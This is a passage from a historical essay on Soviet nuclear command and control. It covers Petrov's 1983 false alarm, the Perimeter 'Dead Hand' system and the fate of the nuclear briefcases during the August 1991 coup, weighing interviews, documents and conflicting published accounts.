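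Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve more than a handful of missiles. He also did not yet trust the satellite system, which had entered service only the previous December. An investigation found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the popular conclusion that Petrov's decision "may have saved the world from an all-out nuclear war." Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), praises Petrov's courage, since the system's designers were proud that computers, not people, made the assessment. But he rejects the popular conclusion because the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff all stood between Petrov and any decision on a response. The alarm had apparently passed through all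 three automatically, and Podvig finds no sign that anyone there was preparing to treat it as real. Even if they had believed it, they would at most have issued the preliminary command and waited for explosions, which would not have come.

This argument depends on the claim that Soviet leaders would not have launched on warning alone. The Federation of American Scientists maintains that they planned to do so, as did the 2001 chapter in Podvig's book. Podvig changed his mind because of handwritten notes that Khromov made in a copy of the book. Khromov explained that the Russian term Western writers had taken to mean "launch on warning" meant firing while an attack was under way, after the first warheads had landed. He wrote that a launch order could be issued only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

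Khromov is only one witness, though a well-placed one. Podvig says that, as far as he remembers, nothing he learned from Khromov has conflicted with the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a Soviet official. Geography also supports the revised account, because Soviet radars would have detected missiles too late for a considered decision, and satellites added little time. But in his 2025 paper Podvig concedes that the system technically allowed a launch on warning. Frightened leaders might therefore have abandoned the policy of waiting for explosions, but the equipment itself required a preliminary command.

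Podvig's version is still the more convincing one, because other false alarms ended the same way without an intervention like Petrov's. On 13 January 1978, a commander in the Far East who was showing his radar to a visiting party official ran a training programme without telling his superiors. Every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, received a report of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled the report about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the system processed the path of an American missile used for calibration as real. Neither alarm set off the launch procedure.

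In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty of the missile forces' command centres. Officers at only one centre obeyed. Those at the others recognised the order as a mistake and did nothing, although it had come through the proper channel. The order was for an alert, not a launch, and it arrived in peacetime on equipment that the officers knew to be unreliable. Even so, the episode is rare evidence of how custodians behave when an order looks wrong.

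In a very tense year, Petrov made it less likely that his superiors would take a false alarm seriously, and he did not know what they would do if he got it wrong. He most likely did not prevent a nuclear war. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) traces the heroic version of the story in the Western media to 1993. As far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed to have saved the world.

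### Soviet and American vetoes compared

The Soviet system probably gave more people the right to refuse a leader's launch order than the American system does. An American president may ignore the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but their Soviet counterparts apparently had their own terminals and took part in the decision. The difference is greatest for an unprovoked strike. The Pentagon's war room can carry out a president's order for one by following its normal procedure. If the 2001 chapter is right, a General Secretary would have needed his defense minister's help to create a false report of an attack, as well as an officer willing to enter it.

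Soviet leaders also had more time to reconsider, because they could take the reversible step first and delay the irreversible one until bombs had fallen.

Below the top leadership, the Soviet system compares less favourably with the American one. An American aircraft could launch Minuteman missiles without their silo crews, and Perimeter's command missiles could do the same for Soviet missiles. But the Soviet General Staff held an unusually strong position, because it checked the warning, set up the leaders' conference and transmitted the launch order. If it also had the codes, as the Federation of American Scientists believes, the generals could have launched without the General Secretary more easily than he could have launched without them.

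## 1974 to 1985: Perimeter and the limits of its automation

Soviet leaders who planned to wait for nuclear explosions before striking back risked being killed by the first ones. The preliminary command would already have made it possible to send a launch order, but there might be nobody left with the authority to send one. Soviet engineers built Perimeter for that situation. It consisted of sensors, a protected command post and rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Its nickname, the Dead Hand, suggests a machine that fires by itself once everyone in charge is dead, and writers have disagreed since the early 1990s about whether Perimeter was one.

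### A command system that might not survive

The Soviet military had good reason to doubt that it could retaliate at all. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a thesis based on interviews with retired Soviet officials, reports figures from Aleksei Kalashnikov, who once chaired the missile forces' committee on science and technology. Kalashnikov calculated that after a full-scale nuclear attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles. The missile forces' research institute put the figure at 10 percent. Poor communications were part of the problem. For example, only one military cable linked Moscow with the Far East.

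The leaders were another weak point. Igor Illarionov, an aide to Dmitry Ustinov, the arms industry chief and later defence minister, said that neither Nikita Khrushchev nor Leonid Brezhnev wanted personal responsibility for ordering a quick launch, and that a meeting of all the top officials would have taken hours. At an exercise in 1972, officers described a simulated American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked Brezhnev to press a button for a mock reply. General Andrian Danilevich, who was there, told Hines that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked the defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise.

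American missiles made a slow decision look more dangerous. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, dated the Soviet leaders' fear of "decapitation" to the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitaly Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the arms industry, shared that fear. He argued that the Pershings could only be aimed at the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). His department treated the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night.

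The Defence Ministry ordered work on Perimeter in 1974, five years before NATO decided to deploy the Pershings, so the missiles help explain the urgency of those years but not the system's origin.

### When it entered service

The engineers adapted an existing intercontinental missile to carry the transmitter, and flight tests of this command missile began in 1979. The best-known test took place on 13 November 1984. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) recounts that a command missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and transmitted a launch order to an R-36M, one of the largest Soviet missiles, in Kazakhstan. The R-36M rose from its silo about forty minutes after the first missile took off. Western satellites observed the R-36M's flight, but it looked like an ordinary test. Perimeter entered service in January 1985, and test flights continued into 1986.

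Some witnesses gave earlier dates. Kataev told Hines that the command missiles were operational by the mid to late 1970s, and Hines thought this very probable. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had overseen the missile forces' control systems, mentioned a system developed in 1977 that could order launches, and compared it to American airborne command posts.

January 1985 is the better-supported date. A missile that first flew in 1979 cannot have been on duty in 1977, and the November 1984 test fits a system about to enter service. Kataev also told Hines that similar weapons took 10 to 15 years to develop, which gives a date between 1984 and 1989 if counted from the 1974 order. Kataev and Korobushin may have been remembering a forerunner, because Soviet engineers had been working since 1967 on ways to send ready-made orders from headquarters to missile units. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday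 Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) also said Perimeter was built 25 years before, but it took the date from the journalist Nicholas Thompson, so it adds no independent support.

### From the switch to the silo

Perimeter was normally off. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, Korobushin replied that it was to be activated only during a crisis. In a radio interview, Hoffman described a switch that the leader would use to hand the decision to somebody else. This may have been the preliminary command under another name. Either way, the people at the top had to act before anyone lower down could fire.

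Once Perimeter was switched on, its sensors would monitor Soviet soil for nuclear explosions by measuring light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure. An earthquake would shake the ground but produce no flash or radiation, so a combination of signals was much better evidence of an explosion than any one alone.

The system would then test its links to the General Staff. According to Thompson (2009), who spoke with Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Perimeter, working links meant that somebody was probably still alive to order a reply. If about fifteen minutes to an hour then passed without further signs of attack, Perimeter would shut down. If the links were dead, authority would pass at once to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. Podvig describes slightly stricter conditions, in which the reserve post had to have lost contact with both the political leadership and the General Staff.

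Hoffman describes the bunker as a deep underground globe with three duty officers inside. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, also describes three officers but places them under the Ural Mountains in 1985. The Urals post probably came later. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in 2003 that the system's radio stations near Moscow had become vulnerable over the previous twenty years and that a bunker at Kosvinsky, in the Urals, had restored Russian confidence.

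If the officers decided to fire, they would launch the command missiles. These stood just outside the clusters of ordinary silos, in silos built to withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre. Korobushin gave the figure for ordinary Soviet silos as just over 100. Each command missile would fly above a particular group of launchers and broadcast the launch order, and the missiles in those launchers would leave their silos without any action by their crews.

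### Whether anyone could refuse

Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that Perimeter would launch every remaining missile automatically, even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. He said there was no need "for anyone to push a button." Kataev gave Hines a similar account the following June. Once a decision-maker unblocked the system, he said, control would pass to triggers connected to the sensors, and the triggers would launch the command missiles. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office and Kataev took part.

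Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the main Soviet missile research institute, disputed claims that the automatic trigger existed. He told Hines and colleagues in September 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed it, and that his director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had approved it. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized." Korobushin, however, had told Hines that the trigger existed. Akhromeyev evidently rejected it while he was chief of the General Staff, a post he took up in September 1984.

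Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, supported Surikov's conclusion. According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), he said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but stopped because they considered them too dangerous and unreliable. Hines concluded that the trigger had probably reached the design stage, and possibly the prototype stage, but that it was unclear whether the Soviets had ever fully deployed it.

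A 1985 document does much to settle the matter. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes an internal paper by Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's department for military industry. Belyakov complained that officials had paid too little attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the top command would activate in a crisis. He added in brackets that the Soviet Union would notify the adversary.

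Belyakov would hardly have complained that the idea was being neglected if such a system had just entered service. He was well placed to know, and apparently headed the department that Kataev advised. Unlike the interviews, his paper dates from the period itself. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the idea never had enough support among the leadership and that the command system never operated in an automatic mode.

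When Korobushin described an automatic launch, he may have been referring to what would happen after the command missiles took off, which was automatic, and have left out the people who had to launch them. He may also have wanted to impress an American visitor. Hines recalled that Korobushin had brought up the system rather spontaneously and in anger.

Hoffman's description of three officers and Thompson's of a bunker are consistent with the documents. Hoffman also reports that the Soviets considered a fully automatic machine and decided the idea was crazy. However, Podvig cites Yarynich's book for the conditions at the reserve post, and Thompson also relied on Yarynich, so their accounts are not independent. The published accounts also differ on details. Hoffman describes three officers, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost*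 (2009), a summary of Thompson's article, describes a single man in the bunker.

Some writers who call Perimeter automatic also describe a person making the last decision. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper on accidental nuclear war, calls it "an automated system" that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, but later writes that a human operator in an underground facility would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, define automated nuclear use as a computer system that, once turned on, could launch weapons without further human intervention. They present Perimeter as a Soviet deployment of such a system, but it does not meet their definition because, as they describe it, it hands launch authority to a lower-level official. Burr and Savranskaya cite Blair for the view that the automatic trigger became operational,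 but Blair elsewhere called the system "semi-automatic."

Much of the confusion about Perimeter comes from using "automated" both for systems in which a machine decides whether to launch and for systems in which a human decides and machines carry out the order, with no further person able to refuse. Perimeter automated the gathering of evidence and most of the execution, but it very probably left the launch decision to people.

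Podvig admits that outsiders don't know how much freedom the operators had to decide whether to launch. Their instructions may have required them to fire once the conditions were met. In that case they had no right to refuse, though they could still have stopped the launch by doing nothing.

### Fewer people with a veto

Before Perimeter, Soviet retaliation needed officers at several levels to pass on the order and crews to carry it out. Perimeter's command missiles bypassed the intermediate headquarters and the silo crews, so a missile officer who could not bring himself to fire after Moscow was destroyed would no longer have prevented a launch.

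This could also have affected a launch ordered by living leaders. Kataev told Hines that the central command could fire the command missiles itself if it had decided to launch and too little time remained for the normal procedure. The leaders would still have needed the General Staff, and technicians to keep the command missiles working, but not the silo crews. Submarine and bomber crews were harder to bypass. The men Hines interviewed stressed the system's connection with land-based missiles, although none ruled out submarine missiles. Surikov thought that docked submarines could easily have been included.

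The last veto would then have rested with a few duty officers, possibly three. No published account explains whether all of them had to agree. If three officers decided independently, each with a 0.5 probability of being willing to fire, the chance of a launch would be one in eight if all had to agree and seven in eight if any one could launch alone. In practice, officers shut in the same bunker would probably have influenced one another strongly.

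They would also have had very little information. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had several headquarters above him and could telephone his superiors, but the officers in the bunker would get the decision only when they could reach nobody above them. Barrett imagines a Russian official who feels a blast near Moscow, sees on his console that all the conditions for a launch are met, and has about an hour to decide. The attackers in this scenario are terrorists, who have also bombed Washington, but the official cannot know that.

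Barrett also considers meteorites, which can imitate some effects of a nuclear explosion. About eight asteroids a year explode over the Earth with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they are equally likely to strike anywhere, one would explode within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 2,000 years. If Perimeter were on for one month in every ten years, one would explode there while the system was on about once in 240,000 years, and communications would have to fail at the same time. The danger from meteorites is therefore negligible.

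A real bomb from terrorists or a third country is a more serious danger, because a single explosion could both set off the sensors and cut the links to the leadership. One event would then satisfy conditions that seem to check each other, and only the judgement of the people in the bunker could prevent retaliation against the wrong country.

### Time for the leaders to wait

Yarynich regarded Perimeter as a safety measure and told Thompson that its purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake." Leaders who received an ambiguous radar warning could switch it on and wait, then switch it off if the radar had picked up a flock of geese. They did not have to fire on a radar signal alone, because the officers in the bunker could still retaliate if the attack was real.

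The alternative left Soviet leaders dangerously little time. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that Soviet satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but that the military would not consider it confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first landed. If the leaders took ten minutes after that to decide, they would have less than four minutes to spare, since an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site.

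A backup system makes it safer for leaders to wait when they receive a warning of attack. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is real, and *s* the probability that the country can still retaliate if its leaders wait. Firing at once starts a needless war with probability 1 − *p*, while leaders who wait lose the ability to retaliate with probability *p*(1 − *s*). If *p* is 0.1 and *s* is only 0.2, they lose it 8 times in 100. If a backup system raises *s* to 0.9, they lose it 1 time in 100. The probability that firing at once would be a mistake is 0.9 in both cases, but with the backup system, leaders who are terrified of being disarmed have much less reason to do it.

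Perimeter's secrecy fits this purpose better than it fits deterrence. A machine cannot deter an enemy that has never heard of it, which is presumably why Belyakov wanted to announce his. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the Soviet military did not tell even the chief Soviet arms negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, about Perimeter. Barrett suggests that the most important audience may have been Soviet generals, who would agree to wait only if they were sure of retaliation. Alexander Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's Russian sources, said that Perimeter was there "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists."

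The argument holds only if the leaders' main worry was losing the ability to retaliate. Perimeter would not have saved their lives or their cities. A leader who hoped to destroy some American missiles before they took off would still have wanted to fire early. Leaders who did not believe that Perimeter worked would also have felt the same pressure to launch as before, and the system would have added the risk of a mistake in the bunker.

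### The American rockets

The United States had its own communications rockets long before Perimeter entered service. From 1967 to 1991 the Air Force kept the Emergency Rocket Communications System on a small number of Minuteman missiles in Missouri, each carrying a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. If an attack destroyed normal communications, a launch crew could record an order and fire the missile, and the transmitter would broadcast the order to American forces over a wide area.

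Hines considers the Soviet command missiles similar in concept to the American rocket. However, the American rocket sent its message to bomber and missile crews, who kept their vetoes because they would still have had to check that it was genuine and then carry it out. The Soviet command missiles sent the order directly to the missiles to be launched. In that respect they were closer to the American aircraft that could launch Minuteman missiles without their ground crews.

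The American rockets had no sensors to detect whether an attack had taken place and no procedure for passing launch authority to the officers who fired them. A proposal for an American Dead Hand came in 2019.

### Perimeter since the Cold War

Russia seems to have kept Perimeter in service. Thompson reported in 2009 that it was still armed, though he quoted Podvig's description of it as "just another cog in the machine." In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, confirmed to the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that it was operational. His statement is the strongest evidence that it survived, because Perimeter belonged to his forces, but he also had an obvious interest in making Russian retaliation look certain.

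In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the missile forces' main staff, warned that Perimeter might become ineffective as the United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Such missiles could threaten Russian command posts with very little warning, as the Pershings had.

In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in a social media post. President Trump responded on 1 August by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev's post was a threat, so it is poor evidence of the system's condition.

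Russian doctrine has also changed since Yarynich described Perimeter as a reason to wait. The 2020 version allows nuclear use after reliable data on a missile launch against Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as a clear reference to launching on warning, but thinks it may have been meant mainly to make an attacker less certain of the response. He expects that the basic procedures have stayed the same. These official statements do not show whether duty officers still have the last decision, or whether Russia has automated more of the system since 1985.

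## August 1991: The Soviet nuclear briefcases during the coup

In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, who had one of the country's three nuclear briefcases, joined a coup against the president, who had another. President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea, and planned to sign a treaty on 20 August that would give the Soviet republics more autonomy. To stop him, a group of senior officials formed the State Committee on the State of Emergency. It included Vice President Gennady Yanaev, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, chairman of the KGB, the secret police agency that also provided the president's bodyguards. Their envoys reached Gorbachev's villa on the afternoon of 18 August and told him to declare a state of emergency or Yanaev would take power. He refused (Russian Life, 2016). The KGB then held him at the villa until the coup collapsed on 21 August.

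The best evidence of what happened to Gorbachev's briefcase comes from Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, who prosecuted the plotters and published testimony from the officers involved. Tsypkin translated the relevant part of their 1993 book.

### From Foros to Moscow

Nine officers of the General Staff had come to Crimea with Gorbachev, under Colonel V. Vasil'ev. Three at a time kept a 24-hour watch over the president's portable terminal, the Cheget, in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his house. The others stayed at a military resort in nearby Alupka, where they had no radio or television and had to borrow the manager's telephone. The officers took orders only from the president, but the KGB controlled the telephone lines and its guards decided who could enter and leave the grounds.

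At 16:32 on 18 August the lines in the guesthouse went dead and the television screen went blank. One radio telephone could still reach the government exchange at Mukhalatka. Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, who commanded the watch, asked the exchange to connect him with Moscow, but the operators said they could not reach anybody. Three minutes later his signals officer asked them for an explanation, and they said only that there was "a breakdown."

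At about 16:40 a KGB general, Vyacheslav Generalov, took Kirillov to General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters. Kirillov reported that he had lost communications. Varennikov replied that this was how it should be, that the communications centre should be switched off, and that the situation would last 24 hours. He added that the president knew all about it.

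Kirillov went back and kept trying to reach Moscow, but after 17:00 the exchange stopped answering too. At about 17:15 he questioned General Plekhanov, the head of the KGB's bodyguards, who said it was none of his business and told him to keep working. Kirillov then tried the direct line to Gorbachev, which was also dead. The envoys soon left, but Generalov stayed and, at about 19:00, refused to let Kirillov meet Vasil'ev.

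According to The Moscow Times, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, whose General Staff division in Moscow looked after the terminal, learned of the failure after 17:00, asked someone to investigate and went home as usual. At 07:45 the next morning, a duty officer told him that a rockslide near Foros had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had already heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee was in charge, and he did not believe the explanation.

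That same morning Vasil'ev, who knew nothing about the coup, brought the relief crew to the villa. A colonel in the uniform of the KGB's border guards told the officers that their passes were no longer valid, then took pity on them and gave them a transistor radio. On it they heard an announcer say that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. The officers knew he was in good health, because he was due to fly to Moscow that day and nobody had cancelled the flight. After they had waited for more than an hour, the colonel sent them back to Alupka.

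At 8:30 Boldyrev's superior, General V. G. Denisov, ordered him to bring the terminal and its crew back to Moscow. Boldyrev said he could not reach them. After Denisov made a telephone call, one of Kryuchkov's deputies gave permission, and the KGB's telephones began to work again. When Boldyrev passed on the order, Vasil'ev objected that he could not take the duty crew away from the president's villa. Denisov assured Boldyrev that everything would be all right.

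By 14:00 Kirillov's crew had left the villa with the terminal, five hours after their 24-hour watch should have ended. All nine officers took off for Moscow in the president's plane at 19:40. Someone had erased the terminal's magnetic memory, so it no longer worked. At the airport in Moscow the officers handed the terminal and their personal weapons over to representatives of the General Staff.

This testimony contradicts several better-known versions. According to Russian Life, Gorbachev's chief of staff, Valery Boldin, left Foros with the briefcase on 18 August. Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* reported that the plotters had held the release codes for 76 hours. Sokov's chapter in the Sokolski and Tertrais volume, *Controlling Soviet/Russian Nuclear Weapons in Times of Instability* (2013), states that Boldyrev flew to Foros and fetched the terminal himself. According to the officers in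 charge of the terminal, it stayed in the guesthouse with its crew for most of a day after the lines failed, then went straight from them to the General Staff.

Cutting the lines made the briefcase useless, so Gorbachev had lost his part in nuclear command long before it was moved. The plotters may not have given this much thought. Kryuchkov later wrote that the lines were cut to stop Gorbachev from calling Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, or President Bush.

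The prosecutors' evidence is good on events at Foros, because it comes from participants who spoke soon afterwards, and because the crew in Crimea and the exchange in Moscow recorded the failure at the same minute. It is much weaker on the General Staff's command post, where the more important decisions were made. Five other official bodies investigated the coup, four of them in secret, according to *Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup*. The fifth held public hearings on the role of the military leadership, but the transcripts were still unpublished in Russian five years later, according to *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996).

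### Who could have launched

Yazov and General Mikhail Moiseev, the chief of the General Staff, had the other two Chegets. Boldyrev's testimony implies that both were useless once Gorbachev's was disconnected, but Yuri Maslyukov, the arms industry official, said the General Staff could retaliate without the president.

Gennady Pavlov, who had worked on Soviet nuclear systems for 30 years, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 1991. The Los Angeles Times reported his testimony in *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991). *Did Gorbachev Control the Nuclear Button?* presented the prosecutors' conclusion in English. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, returned to the subject later in the 1990s in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a paper for an American commission on missile threats.

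| Account | Unprovoked launch without Gorbachev | Retaliation without Gorbachev |
|---|---|---|
| Boldyrev | Impossible | Impossible |
| Maslyukov | Not addressed | Possible for the General Staff |
| Pavlov | Impossible | Possible, by a more automatic procedure |
| Sokov | Unclear | Possible for Yazov or Moiseev |
| The prosecutors | Possible | Possible |
| Blair, later in the 1990s | Possible for the General Staff | Possible for the General Staff |

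Only Boldyrev ruled out retaliation, and if he meant that literally, he was almost certainly wrong. Soviet engineers had spent two decades preparing for an attack that killed the leaders, so they are very unlikely to have let the whole arsenal depend on one briefcase. Boldyrev was probably describing only the part of the system his division ran. Losing the president's terminal could have disabled the normal way of authorising a launch without affecting the enabling codes held by the General Staff. If so, Boldyrev and Maslyukov disagree very little.

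Their statements do not establish whether the General Staff could have started a nuclear war without an attack. The prosecutors thought it could, because nobody there seemed worried about losing contact with Gorbachev's crew. That is weak evidence, since no foreign attack seemed likely and officers who could retaliate without the president had little reason to panic over a broken cable. Blair's argument was better. He said that the General Staff physically held the codes for unlocking and launching the missiles, and he described control rooms from which its officers could fire land-based missiles by remote command, without the launch crews.

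But an institution may be able to launch missiles when a faction within it cannot. Tsypkin cites Blair's own 1993 book for the view that strong safeguards kept any single part of the leadership from launching a missile. Pavlov told the senators that after the political leaders gave permission, the chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force still had to issue a separate order to fire. Each step also had a time limit, after which the equipment locked again. Yazov could not have started a war from his briefcase alone. He would have needed General Staff officers willing to help him bypass the normal procedure, and probably the service commanders as well.

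### The reported alert of 19 August

Sokov's account is more alarming. He says the defence minister and chief of staff could normally use their terminals only to confer with the president, but could authorise a launch if the forces were already on heightened alert and the president had been out of contact for a long time. He argues that Gorbachev's isolation made both terminals fully functional, and that Yazov or Moiseev used one to put the nuclear forces on alert on the morning of 19 August.

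By Sokov's description, however, isolation met only one of the two conditions. The other was the alert, which had to be ordered from the president's terminal. Sokov infers from the alert that somebody used a Cheget, but a defence minister could presumably have raised readiness with an ordinary order.

Sokov's evidence for the alert itself consists of two recollections. Igor Kudrin, who commanded a strategic submarine, said about two decades later that all the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert that day, ready to fire from the surface even while tied up at the pier. The other recollection comes from a navigator, whom Sokov does not name, in a regiment of Su-24M attack aircraft near Khabarovsk, in the Far East. He said that at 7 a.m. Moscow time the warhead custodians loaded nuclear weapons onto the aircraft, for the first time he could remember. The crews received two envelopes,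 one with arming codes and the other with target information, and had to be ready to take off within an hour of an order. An hour later, that limit was extended to four hours.

American monitoring suggests otherwise. According to *Nuclear Codes and the Coup*, a news report from the following week, the National Security Agency noticed no unusual radio traffic between the General Staff and the rocket forces. Submarines on patrol received only routine messages, strategic bombers stayed in their hangars, and there were no reports of anyone moving or activating tactical weapons.

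Either story could still be true despite these observations. The submarines Kudrin described were in port, where orders could travel by cable, and American intelligence could easily have missed an hour's work at one airfield. But the observations make it hard to accept Sokov's claim that the entire arsenal went on high alert. Some units probably raised their readiness. The loading of bombs near Khabarovsk is possible, but the only source is one anonymous witness.

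If the navigator was right, his story is the most worrying evidence from the coup. The 12th Main Directorate existed to keep warheads away from the units that would use them. By his account, its troops handed over live bombs, with the arming codes, within hours of an illegal seizure of power. General Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the air force and opposed the coup, evidently could not prevent it. The aircraft still needed an order to take off, so the aircrews and whoever could send them that order would have held the last veto.

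### Three claims about who blocked the plotters

Tsypkin reports that Yanaev never received a Cheget, that operators in Moscow switched off the two they still had, and that three commanders agreed to block any orders from the plotters. The evidence for these claims varies.

The claim about Yanaev is the most convincing. Blair had found that if a president died or lost office, a backup Cheget was to be activated for his legal successor, the vice president. Only the military could activate it, and there is no evidence that it did. Yanaev's legal claim to the presidency needed support from the Soviet parliament, whose chairman had declined to join the Emergency Committee. Yanaev was drunk throughout the coup, and his hands shook at his press conference on 19 August. The generals had little reason to give him the symbol of supreme power and risk punishment from Gorbachev or Yeltsin.

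Tsypkin relies on Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Perimeter, for the claim that operators switched off Yazov's and Moiseev's terminals. Yarynich knew the system well, but he published this account twelve years after the coup. Moiseev told the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* soon after the coup that he had made all three briefcases useless by changing the codes. The operators worked under him, so he and Yarynich may have been describing the same act. But Moiseev badly needed to show that he had not helped the plotters. Sokov's belief that the two terminals gained power is hard to reconcile with either account.

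The operators probably did switch them off, but it is less clear when. Boldyrev did not try to find out what had happened at Foros until about 8:00 on 19 August. If the operators also waited until they knew about the coup, Yazov's and Moiseev's terminals stayed connected for perhaps fifteen hours after Gorbachev's went dead.

The commanders' pact is the most famous of the three claims and the least certain in its details. About a month after the coup, Blair told the Senate subcommittee that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force "decided among themselves to disobey any launch orders from the coup plotters." Tsypkin attributes the story to "well-informed sources," and his note seems to refer to Shaposhnikov's memoirs. Shaposhnikov was in a position to know, but he became defence minister after the coup and had a strong reason to emphasise his resistance. Neither Blair nor Tsypkin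 cites a written agreement or gives a date for one.

The three commanders were very likely sceptical of the coup. Shaposhnikov negotiated privately with Yeltsin's side, and later claimed to have planned an air attack on the Kremlin if Yazov ordered troops to storm the Russian parliament. It is less clear whether the three made a firm agreement about nuclear orders.

Their agreement might also have failed to stop a launch. The commanders could have blocked an order to fire by withholding their consent if Pavlov was right that it needed their approval. But if the General Staff could fire land-based missiles by remote command, as Blair believed, it could have bypassed the commander of the rocket forces. The agreement also did not cover the ground forces, which had short-range nuclear weapons. Their commander was Varennikov, the general who had told Kirillov that the dead lines were as they should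 be.

The 12th Directorate usually held the ground forces' warheads in storage, and its leaders' attitude to the coup is unknown. The Soviet military had been withdrawing these warheads from the outer republics since January 1990, when Azerbaijani nationalists reportedly attacked a nuclear storage site near Baku. Sokov warns that information about that episode is very sketchy. The withdrawals made theft by separatists less likely but did not protect against a general in Moscow who could give orders to the guards.

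### Whose side Moiseev was on

Most of these accounts depend on Moiseev. As chief of the General Staff, he could do more to help or hinder a launch than anyone else in the country.

Tsypkin calls Moiseev a supporter of the coup, and Sokov names him, along with Yazov and Kryuchkov, as one of the three men whose collusion took nuclear control away from Gorbachev. The Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) also reported that Moiseev had supported the coup, but the newspaper printed a correction the next day because nobody had established this. On 22 August Gorbachev had made Moiseev defence minister and said he had not supported the coup. Senior American officials told the newspaper they had received conflicting reports.

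Gorbachev's word is some evidence, but he had been a prisoner with no telephone and could not have known what Moiseev did in Moscow. He also soon reversed the appointment and gave the post to Shaposhnikov. The recall of the terminal fits either view of Moiseev, because it completed the president's removal from nuclear command but also took a sensitive device away from a house surrounded by the KGB.

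In the same Italian interview, Moiseev said he had complete control of the arsenal because he had shut the politicians out of the system. He evidently meant this to be reassuring. If it was true, neither the plotters nor the lawful president could order a launch through their terminals, and one general had taken it upon himself to decide who could.

### Reassurance and alarm in the West

On 21 August Bush said he saw no reason for concern, and the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, claimed that nobody had modified the structure of military command "in any way," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms*. Bush's judgement was reasonable because his intelligence agencies had reported routine activity, but Bessmertnykh's statement was false, since the commander-in-chief had been out of contact for three days.

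Several experts were much less calm. Roald Sagdeev, a former head of the Soviet space research programme, told the Los Angeles Times that no coup plotters had ever been able to seize the controls of nuclear weapons before. He said the General Staff combined codes from the president and the defence minister, and he thought the plotters had probably obtained both. Blair worried that an automated Soviet command system would let irrational leaders bypass the officers below them. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist and arms control specialist, said that people usually feared a rogue battery commander or a terrorist with a stolen bomb, but this time control had failed at the top.

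Sagdeev and Blair spoke before the prosecutors had gathered their evidence. The plotters did not take a working briefcase, and the terminal that reached the General Staff was blank. If a launch required a code from the president's terminal, erasing the terminal's memory removed one of the two requirements, unless the General Staff had a copy of the code.

The political scientist Kramer (1991) made this argument within weeks, in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*. Soviet launch procedures required so many people to act in the right order, he wrote, that any disruption made a launch harder. He thought this applied even to legitimate retaliation, which conflicts with what Maslyukov said. Kramer also observed that there had been no hint of any participant considering nuclear use, and no later source has produced evidence that anyone gave, or tried to give, a launch order.

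The barriers were therefore never tested in the situations that matter most. Nobody knows how the operators would have responded to a firm order from Yazov to reconnect his terminal, or whether the three commanders would have kept to their agreement if an American attack had been reported.

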